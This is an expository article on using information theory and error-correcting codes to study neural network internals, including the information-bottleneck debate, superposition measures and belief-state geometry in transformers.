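# Information theory and error-correcting codes as tools for understanding neural network internals

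## Codes, channels and network activations: the background

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures information and determines how much of it a medium can carry reliably. Coding theory, its practical counterpart, supplies rules for writing a message so that a reader can recover it after it has been damaged. Engineers developed both for telephone lines, radio links and computer memory, and researchers who study artificial neural networks have since borrowed the vocabulary. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetical steps, governed by numbers that are set through training rather than by a programmer. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what such a program does inside. Each stage of a network passes numbers to the next, so researchers can ask, as engineers would, how much information those numbers carry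 and how the next stage recovers it.

Only some of these borrowings include theorems as well as terms. Identifying which ones do requires some knowledge of what the terms mean in their original fields.

### The chain from source to destination

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes the engineer's problem as reproducing in one place, exactly or approximately, a message chosen in another. It divides a communication system into five parts. A source chooses the message, a transmitter (or encoder) turns it into a signal, a channel carries the signal and may add noise, a receiver (or decoder) reconstructs the message from what arrives, and a destination gets the result. In Weaver's (1949) example of conversation, the speaker's brain is the source, the vocal system is the transmitter and the listener's brain is the destination.

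The sender and receiver of a message can be in the same place. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, counts a disk drive as a channel because a computer writes a file to it and later reads the file back in the same place. By the same reasoning, the activations halfway through a network can count as a channel.

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. He treated a message as one of a set of possible messages, all of which the system has to handle. The amount of information therefore always depends on which messages are possible and how probable each one is. This is easy to forget when the "message" is inside a neural network and nobody has specified the alternatives.

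### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a message before it arrives. If a message X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, against 2 bits if all four were equally likely, and the code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 gets the average length down to exactly 1.75 binary digits.

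Once a signal Y has arrived, some uncertainty about X may remain. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) measures the average remainder, and the mutual information is the part that has gone:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose a line sends 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred. The line carries 919 bits of information a second, rather than 990, because the receiver can't tell which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty reduces the information received by 0.081 bits per digit. Shannon also considered the extreme case in which noise flips half the digits. Half still arrive correct by chance, but the line carries no information, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. For the same reason, it is a mistake to report how often a guess about a network's internal state is right without giving the rate expected by chance.

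Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, C = max I(X;Y). By Shannon's theorem, codes with arbitrarily low error rates exist at any rate below C, but not above it. Good codes have to work on long blocks, which causes delay. *Lecture 8* (Weissman, Chemparathy and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes capacity as the highest reliable rate from capacity as a maximum that one can compute, and a theorem proves that the two are equal.

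The erasure channel is the simplest example. *Lecture 15* (Mazumdar, 2016) defines it as a channel that erases a fraction p of the bits, so that the receiver sees a blank in place of each one. The receiver learns the bit with probability 1 − p and otherwise learns nothing, so the mutual information is (1 − p)H(X). The entropy H(X) of one bit is at most 1, so the capacity is 1 − p. A channel that erases a tenth of its bits therefore carries 0.9 bits per use, while one that flips a tenth of its bits carries only 0.53, because the receiver cannot tell which bits were flipped.

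Activations are continuous numbers, so the Gaussian channel is closer to the case of a network. The receiver gets Y = X + Z, where Z is random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. If P is the average power of the signal and N that of the noise, the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per use.

A signal-to-noise ratio of 3 gives a capacity of one bit, and a ratio of 15 gives two. Xie's lecture slides, *Lecture 18*, describe capacity intuitively as the logarithm of the number of inputs a receiver can tell apart. Without noise, that number has no limit, so the capacity is infinite.

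### How codes correct errors

A code is a list of permitted patterns, called codewords. If a code uses n binary digits to carry k digits of message, its rate is k/n, and the other n − k digits are redundancy. The distance between two patterns of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. The minimum distance of a code, d, is the distance between its two closest codewords.

A code's minimum distance d determines how many errors it can correct. Chandak (2026), in *Error Correcting Codes*, gives the standard proof. If noise flips t digits of a codeword, the received pattern lies t steps from the sent codeword and at least d − t steps from every other. As long as d is at least 2t + 1, the sent codeword is the nearest, so a decoder that picks the nearest codeword succeeds. If d is 2t or less, some pattern lies within t steps of two different codewords, and the decoder cannot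 tell which one was sent. The code can therefore correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. It can detect up to d − 1 errors, because turning one codeword into another takes at least d flips.

The three-fold repetition code sends 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. Its rate is 1/3, its minimum distance is 3, and it corrects one error per block by majority vote. MacKay sends the message 0010110 through a channel that flips a tenth of all digits:

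| Message | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 000 | 000 | 111 | 000 | 111 | 111 | 000 |
| Received | 000 | 001 | 111 | 000 | 010 | 111 | 000 |
| Decoded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The vote corrects the second block. In the fifth block, two of the three digits are flipped, so the vote gives the wrong result and the decoded message contains an error. On average, the code reduces the error rate from 10% to about 3%. Reaching the reliability of a disk drive fit for sale, one error in 10¹⁵, would take around sixty repetitions.

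Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, introduced a much more efficient code. He was motivated by relay computers that could detect their own errors but kept halting over nights and weekends, when nobody was there to restart them. His seven-digit code carries four message digits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The sender sets the check digits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of three overlapping groups contains an even number of 1s: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; positions 2, 3, 6 and 7; and positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

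Take the message 1100, whose codeword is 0111100, and let noise change the fifth digit, so that 0111000 arrives. The receiver recounts:

- positions 1, 3, 5, 7 hold 0, 1, 0, 0, an odd number of 1s: write 1;
- positions 2, 3, 6, 7 hold 1, 1, 0, 0, an even number: write 0;
- positions 4, 5, 6, 7 hold 1, 0, 0, 0, an odd number: write 1.

The results, read from last to first, form 101, which is binary for 5. The fifth digit is wrong, and flipping it restores the codeword. Each position belongs to a different combination of groups, so the pattern of failed checks identifies the wrong digit.

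The code has rate 4/7 and minimum distance 3, so it corrects one error in seven digits. Each of the 16 codewords has 7 neighbours one flip away, so the codewords and their neighbours make up all 16 × 8 = 128 seven-digit patterns, leaving none to indicate a double error. If the noise had also flipped the first digit, 1111000 would have arrived, the checks would have pointed to position 4, and the decoder would have produced 1110000, a valid codeword for a different message. Whenever more than one digit is flipped, the decoder returns a wrong codeword with no sign of failure. Shannon pointed out that redundancy has to suit the particular noise it is meant to combat.

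### Activations, features and superposition

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's output for a given input is a list of numbers called its activation, and each entry in the list is a neuron. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every component reads from a shared vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it.

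A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is French". Features are sparse when only a few are active on any one input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work with the hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a direction, so an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A feature's direction need not line up with a single neuron, and in the residual stream nothing in the architecture encourages it to.

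Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, where the readout of one feature picks up a false signal from others that are active. For example, a two-dimensional layer can represent three features A, B and C with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A weighted sum along each feature's direction then reads that feature back.

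| Strengths of A, B, C | Activation | Readouts | Readouts after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, the weaker one can vanish. When all three are active, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input. Whether this matters depends on how sparse the features are. If each feature is active on one input in twenty, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of inputs. If each is active half the time, two or more coincide on half of inputs. Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements, including triangles, in small networks trained on artificial data, but cautioned that it is very unclear how far the result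 extends to real networks. Determining how many features a layer can hold in this way is a separate and harder problem.

Error correction adds redundancy, as when Hamming's code uses seven digits to carry four, whereas superposition compresses, as when the triangle represents three features in two dimensions. This compression is possible because features that are rarely active have low entropy. Three on-or-off features carry 3 bits between them if each is active half the time, but only about 0.86 bits if each is active one time in twenty. A network might do both, removing redundancy from its input and then adding its own, as engineered systems do, but a researcher who reports "a code" in a network should specify whether it means compression or error correction.

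### Laying the chain over a network

The obvious way to map a communication system onto a neural network is to treat the input text as the source, the early layers as the encoder, the activation at some middle layer as the channel, the later layers as the decoder and the prediction as the destination. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Nina Panickssery instead treats the components of a transformer as the channels, which read from and write to a global state, the residual stream. Both mappings are reasonable, but neither is meaningful until someone specifies what the message is, what counts as noise and what decodes the message.

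How much of a message an activation can hold depends on what we count as the message. The answer to "is this text French?" carries at most one bit, while a hundred characters of the text itself carry about 240 bits, using Shannon's estimate that English is about 50% redundant. One activation could hold all of the answer but almost none of the text. Losing information isn't always a failure, since a network that sorts texts by language does well to discard everything else. Panickssery's post describes compression as choosing a signal one cares about and treating everything else as noise, and adds that we have a good idea which signals those are. A commenter doubted that we do, and the doubt seems fair, since even "feature" lacks an agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which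 a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last but don't commit to any of them.

Noise is the hardest of the three to apply to a network, because a trained network in ordinary use is deterministic, so the same input gives the same activation up to small numerical differences. Shannon used the term distortion for cases where the received signal is a definite function of the transmitted one. If no two inputs give the same output, the receiver can in principle undo the distortion entirely. A network without noise therefore loses information only where it maps different inputs to the same activation, and for continuous activations the Gaussian formula gives infinity when the noise is zero.

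Researchers therefore have to identify a source of noise. Dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, is truly random and resembles an erasure channel, although a zero can also be a neuron's actual value and so does not always indicate an erasure. Interference is deterministic given the whole activation, but it looks random to the readout of a single feature, much like cross-talk from other lines on MacKay's telephone. Variation in the input is a third candidate, since a thousand French sentences give a thousand activations and a decoder that looks only for "French" has to handle the variation. A fourth is numerical rounding, because computers store activations to limited precision.

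The choice can change the answer by a large factor. Suppose that rounding errors are a thousandth of the size of the signal. The power ratio is then a million, and the Gaussian formula gives about 10 bits per dimension. Suppose instead that interference is the noise and the ratio is 3. The formula now gives 1 bit. A layer of a thousand dimensions has a capacity of 10,000 bits or of 1,000, with not a single weight changed. (Both figures treat the noise as Gaussian and independent in each dimension, which is generous.)

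The decoder matters just as much, because mutual information assumes an ideal decoder and actual decoders differ in what they can recover. In the second row of the triangle table, feature B is present at strength 0.4, but the weighted sum returns −0.1, so a linear decoder followed by a ReLU outputs 0 and misses it. A nonlinear decoder that uses the fact that at most two features are ever active can recover both strengths, 1 and 0.4, exactly. Engineers usually design an encoder and decoder together. Training likewise shapes a network's earlier and later layers together, but researchers add their own decoder afterwards. Panickssery points out that activations are part of a larger system whose other components read them, and that training has not optimised them to inform a human reader. A researcher may therefore decode a feature that the network does not read, or fail to decode one that it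 can.

### When a borrowed idea earns its place

Shannon was wary of borrowing loosely from information theory. In *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) wrote that applying it in other fields "is not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" but requires hypothesis and experimental verification. For neural networks, this suggests that a borrowed idea is worth using if it predicts a measurement that a plain description of the network's weights, sums and activations would not.

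Each output of a network adds up many small contributions, so we would already expect the network to keep working after someone deletes a few of its neurons. Calling it "redundant, like a code" for that reason adds nothing to the explanation. The claim that activations form an error-correcting code makes a more specific prediction. If we push an activation away from its usual value by growing amounts, the later layers should cancel small pushes almost completely, then switch to a neighbouring codeword once the push passes about half the distance between the two codewords. A smooth function without codewords would more naturally let the error grow with the push. However, a nonlinear function with flat stretches also absorbs small pushes, so the prediction is much stronger if we specify the distance beforehand.

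Stephen Wolfram observes in *Error-correcting codes* that the known codes tend to rest on rather special mathematical structures, which seem unlikely to occur in a system like the brain. The same doubt applies to a network that nobody designed, although the decoder is harder to find there than the codewords. A repetition code needs no special structure, and Shannon proved his theorem by averaging over codes chosen at random, almost all of which are close to ideal when the blocks are long. But Shannon also noted that building a code by the method of his proof is generally impractical, and a randomly chosen list of codewords offers no decoding shortcut like Hamming's three checks. A network could easily end up with well-separated patterns and have no efficient way to map a damaged one back to the right place.

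## Measuring how much information a layer carries

Mutual information is an appealing measure of what a layer does because it is expressed in bits and doesn't depend on how the layer arranges its neurons. Reversibly rotating, stretching or scrambling an activation doesn't change how much information it carries about the input. This invariance is also the measure's main weakness, which became clear only after a long dispute over some very small networks.

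### The information bottleneck

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed describing each layer by two numbers. If X is the input, Y the correct label and T the layer's activation, the first number is I(X;T), the information that the layer keeps about the input, and the second is I(T;Y), the information that it keeps about the label. On their account, a good layer keeps what bears on the label and drops the rest, so it makes

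I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

as small as possible. This trade-off is the information bottleneck. The number β sets the price: with β = 5, one more bit about the label is worth up to five more bits about the input. Neither number can rise from one layer to the next, because a later layer receives the input only through the earlier ones.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and about the label during training. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely strings of 12 binary digits, so it carried 12 bits. The label depended only on which of 64 groups the input belonged to, so a layer could drop from 12 bits to 6 or fewer without losing any information about the label. They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, with layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2.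 Each neuron used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate the mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and counted which inputs landed in which bins.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases in training. During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to randomness in the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples to estimate how to change the weights. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches were much larger than the average estimate, so the weights wandered at random among settings that fitted the data. They argued that this wandering erases detail about the input, and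 believed that it largely explains why deep networks do well on examples they were not trained on. They also concluded that attempts to interpret single neurons may be meaningless, because a huge number of different networks carry nearly the same amounts of information about the input and the label.

Critics soon tested these claims. Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with ReLU in place of tanh, and the compression phase disappeared. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) recounts this result, though its title reports compression when the estimators adapt to the activations. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), Saxe and colleagues also found the same behaviour with and without random batches, which is evidence against randomness as the cause of compression. *Information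 Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a heated response to the critique: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". In the original networks, however, the correct value of the mutual information never changes.

### Why the correct value never changes

The argument takes only a few steps. Because the network is deterministic, the input X fixes the bin that the activation T falls into, so once we know X, no uncertainty about the bin remains. The mutual information between the input and the binned activation is therefore just the entropy of the bins:

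I(X; Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T)).

Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the layer copies it. Ten bins give 3.3 bits of mutual information, a thousand give 10 and a million give 20. Each tenfold increase in the number of bins adds another 3.3 bits, so the true mutual information, which the binned value approaches as the bins shrink, is infinite. If the layer divides X by a thousand instead of copying it, the bins must be a thousand times narrower to give the same figures, but the limit is still infinite.

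With a finite set of inputs, the growth stops when every input has a bin to itself. A tanh neuron never levels off completely, so different inputs get different activations unless the weights happen to line up in a way that has probability zero. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the input. For the 4,096 patterns that means 12 bits, at every layer and at every moment of training. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) points out that this holds even for a layer of one neuron. (A ReLU can merge inputs, so for finite inputs the argument doesn't carry over to it directly.)

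Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain what the binned measurements had been tracking. One of their examples is a single tanh neuron that learns to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. Its output is roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), and the weight w grows during training. If the four inputs are equally likely, an early and a late stage compare as follows:

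| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1, 3 | True value | With 30 bins | With 2,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.920, −0.757, −0.371, 0.207 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.989, 0.885 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits | 1.5 bits |

The first two outputs in the lower row differ only in the sixth decimal place, but someone reading them at full precision could still identify all four inputs, so the neuron has lost no information. It has pushed inputs of the same class so close together that they fall into the same bin, which makes the binned measurement show a loss. The "compression" in the earlier experiments was therefore clustering. This also explains the ReLU result, because a ReLU bunches some activations at zero and lets others spread out without an upper limit, and the two effects roughly cancel.

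Clustering is a real effect, so Goldfeld and colleagues looked for a sound way to measure it in bits. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron as part of the network itself, not only when measuring. Each layer then becomes a Gaussian channel, and its mutual information is finite and roughly equal to the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable despite the noise. Small amounts of noise barely reduced accuracy. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a network made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

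The noise level then matters as much as the bin width did. In the single-neuron example with little noise, the mutual information rises as the outputs separate, then falls in two steps as the three inputs of one class merge. With a lot of noise, those three inputs are indistinguishable from the start, and the mutual information only rises. The same learning process therefore shows compression at one noise level and none at another. The number of samples needed for estimation also grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For the small tanh network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that using more made no difference.

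They used this method to retest the link between compression and performance on new examples. A noisy version of the original network did compress, and it classified 97% of test cases correctly. When they constrained the weights so that neurons rarely reached the flat ends of the tanh curve, compression almost disappeared and accuracy was 98%. In the unconstrained network, the error measure on test data began to rise after about 3,200 epochs while two of the layers kept compressing. These results show that good performance doesn't require compression, though two small networks can't prove that compression is irrelevant. Binning also reached a practical limit in the digit network, which is tiny next to a language model. Even with just two bins per neuron, nearly every image had its own pattern in every layer throughout training, so the binned entropy stayed at its maximum.

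Three participants in a short research sprint ran into similar trouble with even smaller networks. They trained 20 networks to return the first bit of a five-bit sequence and 20 others to return an arbitrary but fixed bit for each sequence. They expected the second group, which had to memorise a table, to have more similar internals. To measure similarity, they divided the mutual information between two layers by the layers' joint entropy and averaged the result over all pairs of layers. They counted two activations as equal if they differed by less than about 0.00001 per neuron. Because there are only 32 five-bit sequences, any layer that keeps them all distinct carries 5 bits of information, whatever it computes. The memorising networks seemed to share slightly more information at the low end, but the results were too messy to support a conclusion, and comparing a network with itself did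 not give the maximum similarity score. The participants judged the measure arbitrary and concluded that they had tested only a proxy for their theory.

### Information present and information usable

*Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (johnswentworth, 2023) suggests that a network with random starting weights throws away nearly all information, so training would have to build every channel piece by piece. Longer channels would take more training pressure, and each channel would carry as little information as the task allowed. Information would then travel long distances inside the network only if distant parts of its environment shared it. The network's internal summaries would therefore match real regularities in the environment, which would greatly help people trying to interpret the network.

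Erik Jenner replied with the counterexample of a network with random weights, layers of equal width, and a reversible nonlinear function. A random square matrix has an inverse with probability one, so we can recover the input exactly from the output. The mutual information is therefore as high as it can be before any training. johnswentworth accepted that this was probably right for networks viewed in the simplest way, and suggested treating the weights as unknown. Someone who doesn't know the weights can't run the network backwards, so they would learn much less about the input from the output. But he doubted that anyone could compute the mutual information this way.

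Another commenter, MadHatter, compared a randomly initialised network the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model, with the trained GPT-2, treating the activations of both as Gaussian. The estimated mutual information fell from 142 at the bottom of the residual stream to 98 at the top, which seemed high for a network supposed to pass on almost no information. The estimate also shrank as he used more data, and he couldn't tell how much of it was sampling error.

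Jenner's diagnosis was that a random network does pass information along, but not in an easily usable form, and that mutual information doesn't capture the difference. We can make the idea precise by restricting the decoder. Score a guess about Y by −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the right answer, and choose a family of permitted decoders, such as all linear ones. The usable information is then

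(average score of the best guess without the activation) − (average score of the best permitted decoder that sees it).

If every decoder is permitted, usable information equals mutual information. The two can differ if only linear decoders are permitted. Suppose two neurons independently take the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be their product. The pair determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the two neurons correlates with Y, so a linear decoder gets 0 bits. If the next layer computes the product and stores it, a linear decoder gets the full bit. Mutual information with Y can never increase from one layer to the next, but usable information can, and much of what we call computation is this increase.

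The definition also makes part of the scarce-channels idea defensible. A random network destroys no information, but it might well contain almost none that later layers can use without further training. Testing that claim requires first specifying which decoders count.

### Counting bits with a binary autoencoder

More recent measures fix the decoder in advance. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted middle stage. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, restrict the middle stage to zeros and ones. Their autoencoder takes an activation h with d dimensions, forms 4d weighted sums, and replaces each sum with 1 if it is zero or more and with 0 otherwise. A second set of weights turns these bits back into an approximation of h. Training penalises three things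 at once: the reconstruction error, the entropy of the bits, and any correlation between pairs of bits. If bit i is on for a fraction pᵢ of the inputs, the estimated entropy is the sum over all bits,

H ≈ −Σ [pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log₂(1 − pᵢ)].

(The formula as printed in the paper has only the first term, which would count a fair coin toss as half a bit.)

To test the estimate, Cho and colleagues generated artificial activations with 2,048 dimensions by switching r fixed directions on or off at random, so that the true entropy was r bits. The estimates matched r for values up to 512, but were too high when they removed the penalties on entropy and correlation. They then ran Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, on 262,144 texts and trained a separate autoencoder for each chosen layer and position. The estimated entropy grew with the number of preceding tokens (words or pieces of words)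 and then levelled off. Deeper layers reached higher values and levelled off after more tokens, but no estimate reached 700 bits. Cho and colleagues interpret the plateau as a fixed bandwidth, meaning that each layer can carry only a limited amount of information about the preceding text and discards or distorts the rest.

The levelling-off doesn't justify the word "bandwidth". Channel capacity is a maximum over all possible inputs, but this measurement used only ordinary text. The layer may be full, or predicting the next word may require nothing more from the distant past. To find out which, one would need to feed the model text designed to demand more memory and see whether the plateau moved.

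The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the bits are independent. The artificial data set with r = 512 contained 65,536 activations, and choosing one item from a list of that length takes only 16 bits. The figure of 512 therefore describes the process that generated the data, and it is right because that process switched each direction independently. Any figure above 18 bits for the 262,144 texts is the same kind of extrapolation, but with language there is no guarantee that the bits are independent. Removing correlations between pairs of bits doesn't solve this. In Hamming's seven-digit code, every pair of digits is uncorrelated when the messages are random, so the formula would count seven bits instead of four. Because it can't distinguish check digits from message digits, the formula is poorly suited to testing whether a network uses an error-correcting code.

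In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues gave the model film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, preceded by up to eight solved examples. Adding examples lengthened the text but lowered the estimated entropy at the final position. They conclude that models learn from examples in the prompt partly by removing information that the task doesn't need. This is largely consistent with the information bottleneck, since the answer is a single bit, but the compression happens while the model reads a prompt rather than over thousands of epochs of training.

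### Turning entropy into a number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use entropy to count features instead of bits. They start from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. They add up the strength of each feature over a large sample of inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives that feature's share pᵢ. The effective number of features is

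F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and the degree of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker features count for less. Ecologists use the same formula for the effective number of species in a habitat. A ψ above 1 means, on this account, that the layer represents more features than it could hold without interference.

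Shannon's theorem on lossless compression gives the average number of bits needed to transmit symbols drawn one at a time with probabilities pᵢ. Bereska and colleagues use it to justify F, which they describe as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. The theorem doesn't establish that minimum, because here pᵢ is a share of total activity and many features can be active at once. If 100 features are always on at the same strength, the activation never changes and carries no information, yet F is 100. If exactly one of the 100 is on at a time, each equally often, the activation carries 6.6 bits, and F is again 100. It is better to treat F as an index of diversity, which may be useful but isn't backed by Shannon's theorem.

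F passes some reasonable tests as an index. In 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons, its values from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' own weights. A more demanding test used small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. F came to 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When Bereska and colleagues forced the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions, ψ rose to about 1 and stayed there, and the networks began to fail as the squeezing continued. These tasks use most of their features on every input, so superposition shouldn't work for them, and F matched the point of failure quite well. This is the best evidence that F measures something about the network as well as the autoencoder.

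The absolute numbers are less reliable. With a weak penalty on activity, F kept growing as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer pieces. With a stronger penalty F levelled off, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper gives 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another, or about 11 and 20 times the layer's 512 dimensions. The method also assumes that each dictionary entry is a real feature, that features are directions that contribute independently, and that a stronger feature matters more. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate such assumptions and recommend using the method only to compare networks measured with identical settings.

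They made such a comparison to test a prediction by Elhage and colleagues about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. If interference between overlapping features makes networks vulnerable, then adversarial training, which trains a network on such examples, should reduce superposition. The results were mixed. When image classifiers had to distinguish only two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%. Among single-layer networks, those with 8 hidden neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them even on ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

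Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one with too little capacity has to prune features. However, moderate adversarial training sometimes raised the feature count where stronger training lowered it, and the trend was statistically weak for the fully connected networks. The results still contradict the prediction that superposition always falls, at least if F tracks superposition in these networks as it does in the toy ones. F does not measure which features overlap, so the number of features could grow while the harmful interference between them shrank.

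All these measures apply to activations, which carry information about the current input and change with it. A network's weights store a separate quantity of information, about the training data, which stays fixed once training ends. Researchers express this quantity in bits per parameter, a parameter being one of the numbers that training adjusts. If a network with a million parameters has memorised two million random coin tosses and can report each by its number, it stores two bits per parameter. Random data are useful for this measurement because the network cannot work them out from a general rule and has to memorise them. A billion parameters of 16 bits each could hold at most 16 billion bits, while the binary autoencoder measures a few hundred bits in one activation of a model of about that size. The two quantities may complement each other. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep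 Learning?* (2023) describes toy experiments with 216 networks, in which measures of the information in activations predicted performance on new examples better when combined with a measure of how much the weights retained from training.

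## What a next-token predictor needs to keep about the past

The measures described so far estimate how much information an activation carries, but they don't specify what that information should be. For a network trained to predict the next token in a sequence, a theory called computational mechanics can specify this in advance if we know which process generated the sequence. We can then predict where the network's activations should lie.

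### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence by moving at random among hidden states and emitting a token at each step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Mess3, a common example, has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter for its new state with probability 0.85 or one of the other two letters, each with probability 0.075.

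The belief state is the list of probabilities that an observer who knows the process should assign to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far. Write this list as a row η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token x. Seeing x changes the belief to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied to a moving target.

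Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees an A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the update runs as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After allowing for a move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Probability of emitting B | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
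| Belief after AB (product divided by its total) | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The sequence BA gives (0.593, 0.355, 0.052) instead, so a predictor that only counted letters would lose information. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probability to every possible continuation, so an optimal predictor doesn't need to distinguish them. If the model of the source has no superfluous states, two histories that lead to different beliefs give different probabilities to at least one continuation. The belief is therefore the ideal summary in the information bottleneck sense, with the whole future in place of the label.

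### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and complete ignorance at the centre. Each letter acts as a function that maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one near a corner. After an A, for instance, state 1 has a probability of at least 0.37, whatever the observer believed before. After any letter at all, then, one of the three states has at least that probability, which leaves a hole around the centre of the triangle. The next letter maps this hole to one of three smaller holes, the letter after that to one of nine, and so on. (The smaller triangles overlap slightly near the sides, so they can cover parts of some holes.)

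Repeatedly applying a fixed set of shrinking functions in this way typically produces a fractal, a shape with structure at every scale. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) treats belief updating in general as a process of this kind, and *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) connects the dimension of the resulting set of beliefs to memory. If the dimension is d, recording beliefs twice as finely takes about d more bits. Exact prediction can therefore require unlimited memory even when the source has only three states.

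### Finding the triangle in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream on sequences from Mess3. It received only the letters, at most ten at a time. For each input they worked out the correct belief b and recorded the activation a at the end of the last layer. They then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that make

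b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. The projected activations reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, equivalent to a typical error of 0.02 in a probability.

A regression with 64 dimensions to choose from might find a triangle in almost any data, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each activation's target was another input's belief, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

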